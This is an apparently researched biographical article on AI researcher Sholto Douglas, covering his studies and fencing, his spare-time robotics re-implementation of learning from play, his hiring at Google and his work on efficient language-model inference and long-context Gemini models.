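# Sholto Douglas: from Robotics in Sydney to Google DeepMind and Anthropic

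## Education and early work, by his own account

Sholto Douglas is an Australian AI researcher who has worked on language models at Google and at Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude. He also fenced for Australia, so the International Fencing Federation (FIE) has profiles of him. FIE's *DOUGLAS SHOLTO* gives his date of birth as 24 February 1996. According to FIE's *DOUGLAS Sholto*, a longer profile, he graduated from the University of Sydney in 2019 and started as a business analyst at McKinsey Digital. He spent his nights and weekends on robotics projects, which drew Google's attention after he published them on a blog. He joined Google in about 2022 and worked on Gemini, its family of language models. The year is an estimate based on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's 2024 interview with him, *Sholto Douglas & Trenton Bricken — How LLMs actually think*, in which Patel cited the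 researcher Noam Brown as saying that Douglas had been in the field for only a year and a half. By the time Patel interviewed him again, in May 2025, Douglas had moved to Anthropic and was working on reinforcement learning.

### The technical terms

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next token, which is a word or a fragment of one. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers. Given "the cat sat on the", the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training adjusts the numbers a little at a time so that the token that came next in the original text gets a higher probability. The first and broadest stage, pre-training, uses very large amounts of text and other data, and the resulting model can write, answer questions and code. In the 2024 interview, Douglas pointed out that text is convenient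 for this. Researchers who work with images have to decide whether the model should predict single pixels or some more abstract description of the picture, while those who work with language can "just predict the next token".

Inference means running the trained model to produce output. The model produces one token, adds it to the text so far and runs again, so a long answer takes thousands of runs. A company trains a given model once but pays for inference every time somebody uses it, which is why the cost of inference later became part of Douglas's job. Training and inference both need chips that can do many multiplications at once. Google designs its own, the TPU (tensor processing unit), and lends some for free to outside researchers, as it did to Douglas.

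Douglas first encountered reinforcement learning (RL) in robotics, years before he applied it to language models. In RL, a model tries something, a program or a person scores the result, and training makes whatever scored well more likely. A robot arm learning to open a drawer, for example, might get one point if the drawer ends up open and nothing otherwise. Nobody has to show the arm the right movements, but an arm that starts out moving at random may hardly ever open the drawer, and without any points it has nothing to learn from.

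The scaling hypothesis is the view that larger networks trained with more data and computing power will keep gaining general abilities. If it holds, work on making networks larger achieves more than work on clever designs for particular tasks. Douglas told Patel that an essay arguing for the hypothesis, by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, changed his mind about how to solve robotics. His example was the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3, OpenAI models of much the same design but very different size. GPT-3, the larger one, could learn a new task from material in its input, which researchers had not really seen before. He acknowledged that scale might be only part of the reason.

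### Sydney, Beijing and Hong Kong

The fullest account of Douglas's early years is *About*, a short piece on his blog in which he introduced himself as a recent graduate of Sydney University in Mechatronic (Space) Engineering. Mechatronics combines mechanical, electrical and software engineering and is a common way into robotics. His advisers were Ian Manchester and Stefan Williams, both roboticists at the university.

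Other records confirm the university and the engineering degree but add a second degree. Australia's Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade printed a booklet of scholarship winners for a dinner at Parliament House in Canberra on 28 November 2016. It lists Douglas as enrolled in both a Bachelor of Engineering (Mechatronic) and a Bachelor of Commerce (Business analytics). The Australian Olympic Committee's 2017 article *Australian team fences into the history books at World Champs* also described him as a commerce and engineering student. Douglas's blog profile omits the commerce degree, and in the 2024 interview he said only that he had studied robotics. These records show only that he was enrolled. Nothing contradicts his own statement that he graduated, but no independent source confirms it, since FIE took its biographical details partly from his LinkedIn profile.

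The scholarship is better documented. It came from the New Colombo Plan, a government scheme that sends Australian undergraduates to live, study and do work placements in the Indo-Pacific. DFAT's *New Colombo Plan Scholarships Program* (2026) lists Douglas among the scholars from the 2017 round, which made 105 awards, who completed their programme. DFAT's *Scholar returns from China determined to help build Australia’s artificial intelligence ecosystem* (2019) calls it a 2018 scholarship. Perhaps he won the award in one year and travelled in the next.

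According to his entry in the 2016 booklet, Douglas, then 20, intended to study machine learning, economics and engineering at Tsinghua University in Beijing, followed by a venture capital internship and research in artificial intelligence. In 2024 he told Patel that he had always thought AI was one of the best ways to influence the future. The government's booklet had recorded his interest in the field more than seven years earlier.

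Douglas did most of what he had planned. He wrote of a year split between Beijing and Hong Kong; according to FIE, he spent one semester at Tsinghua. In Hong Kong he spent six weeks at Zeroth.AI, a venture capital firm that invested in AI start-ups. He also interned at JD.com, a Chinese online retailer that he compared to Amazon. According to DFAT, his task there was to identify trends in AI and parts of the business where the technology could have a strong effect, which was closer to consulting than to research. He told the department that he wanted to "help build Australia's AI ecosystem" with some of the energy he had found in China, but his later career took him abroad instead.

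His profile lists three more internships, all in Sydney, and his own account is the only evidence for them. One was at the Australian Centre for Field Robotics, the university's institute for robots that work outdoors and in other uncontrolled settings. The others were at Gronade, an analytics consultancy, and Language Confidence, which makes software that corrects spoken English.

### McKinsey and the failed applications

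McKinsey Digital is the part of the management consultancy McKinsey that advises on technology. Douglas told Patel he had written in the first line of his cover letter that he was applying to learn what people do, "so that I can understand how to automate work". Anyone who wants to automate office work needs to know what it consists of, and a consultant sees the inside of many organisations in a short time. Douglas said that in many respects he got the insight he wanted, but he gave no example.

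Douglas said that things often fail to happen in large organisations because no one cares quite enough and no one will answer for the result. Patel gave the example of a manager who asks after a month how a task is going, hears that it needs lawyers, and gets the same answer later, though nobody has called any. Douglas thought that much of what McKinsey's clients pay for is temporary access to people they could not otherwise hire, who push such problems through. He came away with the habit of appointing himself the "directly responsible individual", the one named person who must see a task finished, whenever he noticed that a task had no such person. He told Patel that pursuing a thing to the end is "arguably the most important quality in almost anything".

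He credited McKinsey with at least some of this attitude. He was presumably already persistent, since he had combined two degrees with an international sporting career as a student.

He next applied to graduate programmes, apparently in the United States, that specialised in robotics and RL, but did not get into the ones he wanted. He named neither the universities nor the year. A doctorate is the usual route into a research post, and without a place he continued his own research outside working hours. He later saw an advantage in this, because doctoral students concentrate on one area, while he read papers on language, computer vision and robotics every night and began to notice the same patterns in all of them. That may well be true of him, but it is weaker as advice, because podcasts don't usually interview people who read just as widely after a rejection and never heard from Google.

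### Fencing

Douglas took up foil, the lightest of fencing's three weapons, in his first year of high school, and in 2017 he came 21st of 156 at the world championships in Leipzig. Douglas put his best world ranking at 43rd. In 2024 he told Patel it was "like 42nd", the number DFAT had printed in 2019. The season-end rankings in FIE are lower, at 52nd in 2017/18, his best year, and 66th in 2019/20. He may have ranked ten places higher at some point during a season, but the season-end figures do not confirm this. He also wrote that he had narrowly failed to qualify for the Tokyo Olympics. His last chance was a tournament for Asia and Oceania in Tashkent in April 2021, where only the winner in each weapon would qualify. The Australian Fencing Federation had announced his selection in *Australian fencers vying for Olympic berth announced*. He had a bye in the first knockout round and then lost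 his quarter-final 15–13 to Hans Yoong of Malaysia, according to the bracket on a sports forum, Totallympics' *Fencing FCA Asian & Oceanian Olympic Games Qualifier 2021*. FIE (2021) placed him fifth. The bout was close, but he was three wins short of the Games, so "narrowly" is a little generous. He told Patel he was lucky to have already become world-class at one thing, because it showed him how far very hard work could take him.

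### How reliable the record is

*About* is undated, but its final wording appears to date from between April 2021 and Douglas's move to Google. He could hardly have written that he had missed Tokyo before that month's Tashkent tournament, and he was still at McKinsey. The research he described, on teaching robots from recordings of free play and videos of people, matches Douglas (2020), *Transfer learning from play and language*, from December 2020. Yet he also wrote that he had "just graduated", and FIE gives 2019 as his graduation year. He most likely drafted the text soon after university and added to it later. He wrote it before he had a reputation in AI to protect, and most of what outsiders can check in it is accurate. But it is a self-introduction that ends with an invitation to get in touch, and it lists five internships while omitting his commerce degree and any mention of graduate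 school.

The 2024 interview needs more caution, because Douglas was already successful when he gave it and the interviewer was a friend who opened by quoting praise of him. It is the only source for the cover letter and the rejections. The rejections are easier to believe, since people seldom invent failures, although early failures also make for a better story about reaching Google.

Patel told listeners that Douglas had been "one seat away" from the Olympics, but Douglas's own version was more careful. He said that in one qualifying cycle he had been the next-highest-ranked fencer in Asia, and would have gone if a doping case had removed a team, as happened to the benefit of Australia's women rowers. Those rowers got a late place at the 2016 Rio Games after a Russian crew was excluded, so he was probably talking about Rio and not Tokyo. In the AOC's *Douglas chases Rio dream with help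 of famous friends*, from about the end of 2015, he said that he was one place off qualifying through the world rankings. He was also competing for Australia's single entry in the regional qualifier, but Solly's *Australia still looking to qualify fencer for Rio* reported that by April 2016 that entry had gone to his teammate Lucas Webber. The claim has a real basis in his ranking at one point, but a listener who connected it with his Tokyo attempt would think he came closer to qualifying than he did in either cycle.

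Some automatically compiled career profiles online wrongly list Douglas as starting at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, in 2019 and joining xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in 2023. In 2019 he was finishing his degree and joining McKinsey, where he still worked in 2021. A 2023 move to xAI is also inconsistent with Patel's 2024 interview, when Douglas was at Google and talked about going into the office there over the Christmas break. The podcaster Matt Turck (2025), in *Sonnet 4.5 & the AI Plateau Myth*, gave his path as fencing, then Google's Gemini team, then Anthropic.

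## The robotics projects on his blog and how they led to Google

Douglas published his spare-time research on a personal blog, Sholto's Blog, and the posts are the best evidence of what he could do before Google hired him. The index lists five posts. One is about hierarchical RL, in which an upper level picks intermediate goals, such as reaching a drawer handle, and a lower level works out the movements. Another is about energy models, which are networks that give a low number to plausible combinations of inputs and a high number to implausible ones, so a planner can search for a sequence of actions with a low number. In his profile on the blog, Douglas described both as things he had looked into in the past.

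In *Linearised State Representations for Reinforcement Learning*, Douglas (2020) described a way to simplify planning by changing how a program represents the world. Suppose a robot arm has to move a cup to the other side of a wall. In ordinary coordinates, the straight line between the two positions runs through the wall, so the program has to search for a way around. Douglas trained a network to map each state of the scene to a point in a higher-dimensional space, so that the states along an expert's path fell on a straight line. To plan, the program converts the start and the goal into points, draws a line between them and converts the points on the line back into states. Distance in the new space might also serve as a reward, since it measures how much of the real path is left. An arm learning to open a drawer would then be rewarded for partial progress as well as for finishing. Douglas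 reported that the paths were close to optimal and that the method worked even with images. The post is one paragraph long, gives no figures and refers readers to an older write-up.

### Learning from play

In the main project on the blog, Douglas and Tristan Frizza re-implemented learning from play, a method that Google researchers had developed for teaching one robot many skills. Douglas wrote up the project in December 2020 and March 2021, with links to the code.

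In this method, a person steers a robot arm around a set of objects with no particular task in mind, perhaps opening a drawer, then moving a block and pressing a button. Douglas and Frizza did this in a simulator. A program records the scene and the arm's movements and cuts the recording into short stretches. It treats the last state of each stretch as the goal, and the recorded movements as one way of getting there. As Douglas explained, a few hours of play provide millions of examples because the stretches can overlap. Nobody has to label them. The network learns by imitating the recorded movements, so unlike RL, the method needs no reward.

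Copying is difficult because people reach the same goal in different ways. If half of the recorded paths pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, a network that learns the average will steer straight into it. Learning from play avoids this by specifying which path the network should take. It divides the work among three parts.

The encoder takes a whole stretch of the recording and compresses it into a short list of numbers, called a "latent plan", which describes the path the person took. The planner takes only the first state and the goal, and proposes plans that might connect them. Both produce a probability distribution over possible plans. The actor takes one plan, the current state and the goal, and outputs the arm's next movement, repeating this until time runs out.

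During training the actor works from the encoder's plan. When the robot faces a new task, there is no recording for the encoder to compress, so the actor has to work from the planner's plan instead. Training therefore has to make the actor reproduce the recorded movements and also make the planner's plans resemble the encoder's. It does so by reducing a single number, the loss:

loss = action-reconstruction error + β × KL divergence between encoder and planner

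The reconstruction error measures how far the actor's movements are from the recorded ones. The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero when they are identical. The researcher chooses β, which sets how much the match between encoder and planner counts.

### Choosing β

With β at zero, nothing keeps the planner's plans close to the encoder's. The actor reproduces the recordings perfectly from the encoder's plans, but at test time the planner supplies plans unlike any the actor was trained on, and the robot fails.

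If β is too high, the heavy penalty on mismatches pushes the encoder towards plans that carry no information, because those are the easiest for the planner to match. The actor can mostly manage without a plan during training because it always has the current state and the goal. Once the arm has started to go left, its position shows which path it is on. But at the start of a movement, the actor has no basis for choosing a path, so it falls back on an average of the possible paths. Douglas compared the result to the blurry faces produced by an older kind of image-generating network.

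He and Frizza trained models with a range of values to find one in between, but the reconstruction error was a poor guide. In March 2021 Douglas reported that a β of 0.0003 gave the best overall reconstruction error, but that model performed worse across the board than one with a β of 0.00003. It kept interfering with other objects on its way to a goal, and often moved them so far that it failed the task. It was especially bad at pressing the button, which better-tuned models managed every time. The recordings contained far more play with the block than with the button, and a model that averages over them tends towards the more common behaviour.

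The error is misleading because it compares the robot's movements with the one path the person happened to take. If the planner picks a different path that works just as well, the difference counts as a mistake. An average of several paths can score well even if the robot would fail at the task by following it. Over-regularised models, those with too high a β, also reached a low error sooner, which made them look better early on.

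As a partial remedy, Douglas and Frizza labelled some recordings with descriptions and plotted the corresponding plans as training went on. In a healthy model, the plans for different behaviours separated into clusters early and stayed apart. Douglas called this method "frustratingly qualitative", and they still had to test each model on actual tasks.

The values above apply to an actor that outputs a single movement. For an actor that outputs a probability distribution over movements, the best β was 0.02, because its reconstruction error is on a different scale. In December Douglas had preferred the single-movement actor because the probabilistic actor's random variation often destabilised the arm. By March the two performed about equally well, and he chose the probabilistic actor because its plans captured more of the variety in the recordings.

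### How well it worked

In December the model often completed two-step goals but failed too often to be useful for further research. The March model completed an average of about 11 of the 13 tasks in a sequence and had the most trouble turning the block and standing it upright. Douglas said the video he posted of this sequence was slightly cherry-picked, and gave the average alongside it. He also wrote that the model could reliably complete more than ten tasks in a row, which is too strong if he meant without a failure. A run of 13 tasks with two failures includes 11 straight successes only if both failures fall at the very beginning or end.

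He and Frizza compared models using a stricter test of single tasks. The robot had four seconds for each task, and every object had to finish within 5 centimetres and 30 degrees of its goal. For the button and the dial, the switch had to flip. A block that ended up in the cupboard at the wrong angle counted as a failure. Douglas estimated that accepting such cases would raise the success rate on the cupboard and drawer tasks to about 85%. With unlimited time, the rate was above 90% for most tasks, though not for putting the block in the drawer, where the arm might knock it out of reach. He called the goals "entirely arbitrary" but thought them good enough for comparing models.

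In an informal test of robustness, the robot also picked the block up off the floor. The recordings contained only about five to ten examples of that. Douglas admitted that they could have tested this more rigorously but wanted to move on.

### The faults they had to find

Most of the work went into fixing faults outside the learning method. Douglas and Frizza had first tried to re-implement learning from play for a class in their senior year, and failed. Saving images of the scene took a variable amount of time, often long enough to change the interval between recorded movements. The same command could therefore move the arm a little in one example and a lot in another, so the network could not learn what a command would do. They spent weeks improving the algorithm and found the timing problem only when they came back to the project.

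They also lost time working out how to describe the gripper's orientation. The Google team used three angles, which jump from one extreme to the other at half a turn. Douglas and Frizza switched to quaternions, sets of four numbers that avoid the jump. But a quaternion and its negative describe the same orientation, and the simulator sometimes returned one and sometimes the other. They corrected for that, ran into further trouble and tried more elaborate representations. Finally they went back to the three angles and moved the zero point so that the gripper never came near the jump in normal use, which worked far better than the more complex methods.

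The next fault was that, while people in the Google team's recordings handled the same object several times before moving on, Douglas and Frizza usually touched each object once. Their model learned to do the same, leaving an object after its first attempt even if that attempt had failed. They recorded new data in which they stayed with each object for longer, and the model became much better at trying again and at correcting a partial success. To check whether the new recordings simply contained more contact with objects, they counted how often something in the scene changed from one time step to the next, and found a negligible difference between the old and new recordings. The improvement therefore probably came from the order of the actions, though the check is coarse.

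They had also been ending their training runs too early. They trained their first models on TPUs through Colab, a Google service that runs code online and limits how long a session can last. The loss would fall and level off, and they would start another experiment. In longer runs, the loss began to fall again just after Colab would usually have cut them off. Douglas had not expected that ten hours on a TPU might be too short, though in hindsight he found the lesson a little obvious.

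He wrote that the answer had been "more fundamental fixes" rather than any of the specific techniques they tried. A prospective employer could learn more from this part of the posts than from the success rates, because it showed how he tracked down a problem and that he was willing to publish his mistakes.

### What they did not finish

Douglas and Frizza intended to build on the re-implementation. They wanted to know whether videos of people, which are far more plentiful than recordings of robots, could help a robot learn new behaviours faster. They planned to label a small number of robot recordings and human videos with sentences, so that the encoder would learn to give the same behaviour similar plans whether a robot or a person performed it. Corey Lynch, one of the Google researchers behind the original method, told them that the idea could well work and that his team had considered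 something very similar. He suggested contrastive learning, which pulls examples with matching descriptions together and pushes the rest apart.

To use videos, they first needed a model that could work from images. The model that completed 11 of 13 tasks had relied on the simulator for every object's exact position, which a camera does not provide. A trial run with images gave promising reconstruction errors, but the planner did not match the encoder and the robot performed poorly. Douglas suspected that the planner was too small, β was too low or the training was too short.

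The step is hard even for a well-equipped team. *Language Conditioned Imitation Learning over Unstructured Data* (Lynch and Sermanet, 2021) reports tests of a version that follows typed instructions on 18 kinds of task. It succeeded 88.5% of the time when given exact positions and 68.6% when given images. The tasks and tests differed from Douglas's, so the figures do not show which model was better, but they suggest how much he still had to solve.

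Douglas intended to add language next. The Google method needs sentences for less than 1% of the recordings, because the network learns most of its control from the unlabelled rest. He planned to label a few thousand stretches and use them in a new simulator, which he expected to finish in about a week. He announced this in the March 2021 post, which is still at the top of the front page of Sholto's Blog. The post also has a clip captioned "Updated model from language and pixels", which he presumably added later, since the text describes learning from language and from pixels as work still to do. He gave no success rates for that model, and he published no results on the blog for transfer from human video or for a real robot.

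### From the blog to a job

The main source for what came next is a 2024 interview, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Sholto Douglas & Trenton Bricken — How LLMs actually think*. Douglas was working at McKinsey, having missed out on the graduate programmes he wanted. He said that he did his own research "basically every night from 10pm to 2am" and for at least six to eight hours each weekend day. That adds up to 40 to 44 hours a week, the equivalent of a second full-time job, or 32 to 36 if he meant only weeknights. He was also preparing for an Olympic qualifier in April 2021, so he presumably did fewer hours than that in some weeks.

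During this time, Gwern Branwen's 2020 essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* changed Douglas's mind about robotics. In its introduction to Branwen, *Dwarkesh Patel Interview* sums up the writer's view of scaling as "the triumph of compute over elegance". Douglas had tried several ways of representing the angle of a gripper, but he concluded from the essay that the way to solve robotics was to scale up large multimodal models, networks that handle text, images and other kinds of data together.

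His own results only partly supported the essay. Longer training had achieved more than the specialised techniques he tried, but he had also needed better recordings. No amount of computing power would have corrected the uneven timing or the habit of touching each object once.

The change was probably gradual. In his December 2020 post, months after the essay appeared, Douglas was still planning to get more out of a modest amount of robot data through careful design. He told Patel that his work had "sort of switched in part". No post on the blog describes the multimodal models, and in the interview he did not say how large they were, what data he used or how well they worked. The evidence for this work, which led most directly to Google, is mainly his own recollection.

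The computing power is better documented. It came from Google's free TPU programme, the TPU Research Cloud (formerly TFRC). *Lessons from Two Years of TPU Training in Academia* reports that most students could not otherwise get hardware on that scale. Douglas was using the programme by March 2021, when he thanked the TFRC team and wrote that their support had cut his β experiments to three days. According to the interview, he also had a grant from it for the multimodal models.

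Large models have to run on many chips at once, and Douglas asked questions online about how to do this well. James Bradbury, who was then at Google and had moved to Anthropic by 2024, noticed some of them. As Douglas told it, Bradbury thought he knew everyone who was asking such questions and wondered, "Who on earth are you?" Bradbury then looked at the robotics posts and got in touch to ask whether Douglas wanted to explore working with Google. In this version, unlike FIE's, Bradbury noticed Douglas's questions first, and the blog then gave him a reason to take Douglas seriously.

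Douglas already had some contact with the company, as Lynch had been answering his questions about learning from play since at least December 2020. Douglas did not mention this when he told Patel how he was hired, and there is no sign that Lynch had any part in the hiring.

Douglas still went through the usual selection process despite Bradbury's interest. When Bricken, the other guest, said he had gone through all the standard interviews at Anthropic, Douglas replied that everyone does. Patel thought this was foolish when someone with good taste had already picked the candidate. Douglas defended the interviews as a protection against bias, provided they test the right things.

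Douglas learned only later that the hire had been an experiment. Bradbury and a manager Douglas called Brennan wanted to see what would happen if someone with a lot of enthusiasm and initiative was paired with some of the best engineers Bradbury knew. When Patel asked whether they had done it again, Douglas named Enrique, his closest collaborator, who had not gone to university and who Douglas said was a stronger engineer than he was. But Enrique had come from Google's search division, so the company already knew his work and was taking a smaller risk.

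If Douglas was right about the experiment, the robotics results may have mattered less than what they suggested about him. He told Patel that laboratories look for initiative and the ability to do something at a world-class level. His examples included Andy Jones, whose paper on scaling laws in board games made both Anthropic and OpenAI want to hire him, and Simon Boehm, who wrote what Douglas considers the reference guide to optimising a calculation on graphics chips. Douglas's own posts are not at that level, since they describe a careful copy of a method that Google had already published. They are much stronger evidence of initiative, which Bradbury was looking for. In The MAD Podcast's *Sonnet 4.5 & the AI Plateau Myth* (2025), Douglas explained why a great blog post sometimes counts for more than a doctorate in AI research. His blog helped him, but by his own account, Bradbury read it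 only after noticing his questions about scaling.

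## Work at Google: papers and colleagues' testimony

Douglas probably joined Google around the middle of 2022. He gave no exact date in the 2024 Dwarkesh Podcast interview, but by November 2022 he had a Google email address and was second of ten authors on a paper. *Efficiently Scaling Transformer Inference* (Pope, Douglas and colleagues, 2022) explained how to run a very large language model quickly on many TPUs. Work like that takes months, so he had probably started well before November. A mid-2022 start also fits the estimate based on Noam Brown's remark.

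It is harder to establish which team he was on, because the paper gives every author's affiliation only as Google. In the interview Douglas mentioned his colleagues on "the pre-training crew". His manager Brennan may be the Brennan Saeta listed as a contributor to *Gemini* (2023), the technical report on the first Gemini models. By 2025 he was a co-author of a textbook from Google DeepMind, the laboratory that leads work on Gemini.

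### The first months

Besides Bradbury, Douglas's mentors included Reiner Pope, who later left to start a chip company, and Anselm Levskaya. Douglas called the first two to three months formative and said these mentors taught him many of the principles he still applied. The main one was that hardware limits which algorithms are worth trying. A method that needs little arithmetic can still be slow if the chips have to wait for data, and extra arithmetic done during that wait adds almost no time.

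He applied this to attention, the part of a Transformer that relates each token to the earlier ones. (The Transformer is the network design behind nearly all current language models.) The total computation for attention grows with the square of the text's length, so many researchers look for a replacement that needs less. Douglas thought they overlooked the feedforward block, which processes each token separately. Its computation grows with the square of the model's width, d, which is the number of values that represent one token. By the usual count, this block needs about 16d² operations per token in each layer, while comparing a token with n earlier ones needs about 4nd. The two are equal when n is 4d. For a width of 16,384, which Pope and colleagues used in one of their calculations, that is about 65,000 tokens. In shorter texts, a replacement for attention reduces the smaller of the two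 amounts of computation.

The textbook *How to Scale Your Model* (Austin, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) states the principle more bluntly: a 20% gain on benchmarks is irrelevant if it comes with a 20% loss in hardware efficiency.

### Why generating text is slow

The 2022 paper is the best evidence of what Douglas first worked on. Its main test case was PaLM, a Google language model with 540 billion adjustable numbers, or weights.

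A TPU has to move a model's weights from memory to its computing cores before it can use them. When the model reads a prompt, it can process all the tokens together, so the chips fetch each weight once for perhaps 2,000 tokens. When it writes, the chips have to fetch all the weights again for every token, and they use each weight for just one multiplication and one addition per fetch.

The fastest configuration in the paper stored each weight in one byte and used 64 TPU v4 chips, each of which can read 1,200 gigabytes per second from memory. The shortest possible time per token is therefore:

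540 billion bytes ÷ (64 × 1,200 billion bytes per second) ≈ 7 milliseconds

The same chips, at full speed, could do the arithmetic for one token in only about 0.06 milliseconds. A chatbot serving one person this way would leave the chips' cores idle about 99% of the time.

Pope and colleagues reported 29 milliseconds per token, about four times the calculated minimum. The calculation assumes that the chips read memory at full speed and never wait for one another, but in practice they must exchange results within every layer. It predicts the effect of weight size more accurately than the total time. Storing each weight in two bytes instead of one should add at least 7 milliseconds, and the measured time rose by 8.4, from 28.5 to 36.9.

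The usual remedy for idle cores is to serve many people at once, since each weight then has to be fetched only once for the whole batch. The 29-millisecond figure is for 64 sequences at a time. With 512, each step took about 94 milliseconds, so users waited more than three times as long for each token, but the chip time per token fell by more than half. The faster configuration could process a 64-token message, with 1,920 tokens of earlier conversation as context, and write a 64-token reply in 1.9 seconds.

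### Splitting the model across chips

Each chip has 32 gibibytes of memory, so PaLM needs at least 16 chips even with one-byte weights. The weights of a layer form large tables, and the simplest way to divide a table is to cut it into strips and give each chip one. Every chip then computes part of the answer, and the chips combine the parts over the network. Adding chips makes the strips thinner but does not reduce the amount of data each chip has to exchange. Pope and colleagues found that cutting the table both ways, into roughly square blocks, works better on large systems because each chip then exchanges data with only some of the others:

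strips: communication time = 2BLd ÷ network bandwidth

blocks: communication time = 8BLd ÷ (√n × network bandwidth)

Here B is the number of sequences, L the number of tokens the model is processing in each, d the width and n now the number of chips. The two methods take equally long with 16 chips. With 64, the method that uses blocks takes half as long as the other.

For long prompts in large batches, the intermediate results become bigger than the weights, so leaving the results in place and sending the weights between chips moves less data. By switching between layouts, the team got the chips to 76% of their peak arithmetic speed when reading prompts. The chips reached only 14% in the configuration for fast writing.

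### Sharing keys and values

Attention also requires memory. For every token so far, the model stores a key, which is used to calculate how relevant that token is to later ones, and a value, which holds the information they take from it. A large model does this in many attention heads in parallel. In a conventional model of more than 500 billion weights, processing 512 sequences of 2,048 tokens each, the stored keys and values would take up 3 terabytes, three times as much as the model itself. The chips would have to read all of it for every new token.

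PaLM used an existing technique, multiquery attention, in which all heads share one set of keys and values. In principle this divides the storage by the number of heads. But if each chip handles different heads, every chip needs its own copy of the shared set, and the saving disappears. Pope and colleagues instead gave each chip the keys and values for different sequences in the batch. With 128 sequences on 64 chips, the longest context that fitted was 1,320 tokens with conventional attention, 660 with shared keys and values in the old layout, and 43,000 with shared keys and values in the new layout. The algorithm was useful only with the right arrangement on the hardware, which is the lesson Douglas said he took from his mentors.

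The speeds are now of historical interest. Many newer models use a mixture of experts, which runs each token through only some of the weights. *Entries for July 14, 2026* (2026), a technical blog post, gives the example of DeepSeek V3, which uses about 37 billion of its roughly 700 billion weights for each token. That greatly reduces the arithmetic, but a large batch still needs nearly all the experts, so the chips read almost the whole model at each step and the same minimum applies. The inference chapters of *How to Scale Your Model* cover other techniques, such as adding new requests to a batch while it is running, reusing stored keys and values when requests begin with the same text, and processing prompts separately from generating replies. Much later, SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, published what it calls the first third-party results for TPU inference.

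### The million-token context window

Google announced Gemini 1.5 in February 2024, shortly before Douglas's interview with Patel. Pichai and Hassabis wrote in *Our next-generation model* that it could take in up to 1 million tokens at once, compared with 32,000 for Gemini 1.0. A million tokens is enough for an hour of video or more than 700,000 words. At first only selected developers and companies could use the full million, and Google warned them to expect delays.

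Douglas told Patel that he had not appreciated the value of long contexts until he started working on them. He compared the benefit to solving the problem of onboarding a new employee. Given a whole code base, he said, the model got much better at predicting the next piece of code, an improvement he would normally have expected from a far larger model. He did not say which part of the work was his, and when Patel asked how Google had made such long windows affordable, he replied, "who knows what Google is doing". His earlier research was clearly relevant, though, because long contexts depend on storing and reading keys and values efficiently.

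Douglas's main example was a test with Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers. Researchers gave the model a grammar book and some translated sentences, then asked it to translate. Douglas said the model had learned the language "better than a human expert could, over the course of a couple of months". Google claimed only that it did about as well as a person who had learned from the same material. That person was not fluent in Kalamang and also graded the translations, including their own.

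The model did learn from the material it was given. In *MiniMax-01* (2025), a technical report on a competing model, a later version of Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 16.8 on one measure with no material, 53.7 with half the book and 57.9 with all of it. The full material was only about 133,000 tokens long, so the test used little more than an eighth of the model's context window.

It is also doubtful that the model learned grammar from the explanations. Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, separated the book's translated examples from its explanations and tested each part on Gemini 1.5 Flash, a cheaper model than the Pro version. Their scores measure overlap with a correct translation:

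| Material given to the model | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations only | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Examples only | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |

The examples made up less than a fifth of the book. When the researchers reformatted them and included word-by-word glosses, the score for translation into Kalamang rose to 33.7, not significantly below the score for the whole book. A small translation model trained on the same examples did about as well at translating into Kalamang. The Pro version may make better use of explanations, but the result suggests that the model was closer to matching examples than to using the grammatical explanations.

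Gemini 1.5 Pro was also less reliable at finding facts in long texts than Google's announcement implied. Google reported that the model found a hidden sentence 99% of the time in texts of up to 1 million tokens. In *Needle Threading* (2024), an outside test with a different retrieval task, the model's accuracy fell from 100% on short inputs to about 31% on the longest. The later models described in *Gemini 2.5* (2025) also accept more than 1 million tokens.

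### Linking the teams

Douglas told Patel that he was useful because he understood several stages of the work. He could tell the pre-training team whether an idea would run well on the hardware and how it would affect inference later. For example, designers have to decide before training whether to share keys and values, but most of the benefit of sharing them comes when people use the finished model.

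He also said that he was one of the people the chip designers turned to to find out what algorithms their chips would have to run in three years. According to the textbook, designers have to bet on algorithms two or three years before the first chips are available. Douglas admitted that nobody can make very good guesses that far ahead, and said that much of what he passed on came from his colleagues. His description of this role is plausible, and his publications show that he knew the subject, but they don't show how often the chip designers took his advice.

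### The textbook

*How to Scale Your Model* is a free online textbook about running language models on large numbers of chips. It starts by teaching readers roofline analysis, a way to estimate, before running a calculation, whether arithmetic or data transfer will limit its speed. A TPU v4 can do 275 trillion operations and read 1.2 trillion bytes per second, so it needs to do about 230 operations per byte to stay busy. Each token requires two operations per two-byte weight, or one per byte, so the chip needs to process about 230 tokens at a time.

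Later chapters explain how TPUs and graphics chips work, count the operations in a Transformer and compare ways of dividing training and inference among chips. There are exercises, and two chapters apply the methods to LLaMA 3, an openly available model. The goal is strong scaling, in which doubling the number of chips doubles the speed. This fails once the chips spend longer communicating than calculating.

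The first author, Jacob Austin, said in *Technical Writing with Unit Tests* that such a book was needed because universities tend not to care about this kind of engineering, while the big laboratories treat some of it as a trade secret. Douglas had run into the same problem before Google hired him, when he had to ask strangers online how to train on many chips.

Douglas is second of the book's eleven authors, which suggests he contributed substantially. Austin, the corresponding author, described it in *Conclusions and Further Reading* as a collective effort by many people at Google DeepMind. Pope and Levskaya are also authors, and the introduction credits Bradbury and another engineer, Blake Hechtman, with many of the ideas. This supports what Douglas said about who taught him and means that the methods were not mainly his own inventions.

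*Customizing model configs for TPUs*, in the documentation for Google's language-model training library MaxText, recommends the book. Google Cloud's *Scale a model on TPUs* has passages in almost the same words.

### How much of Gemini's success was his

Brown, who had worked on an AI system that plays the board game Diplomacy, called Douglas "one of the most important people behind Gemini's success". Brown was at OpenAI by then, so he had no obvious reason to flatter a Google engineer, but he also couldn't watch Douglas work. He presented the judgement as something people in AI knew, so it is better evidence of Douglas's reputation than of what Douglas did.

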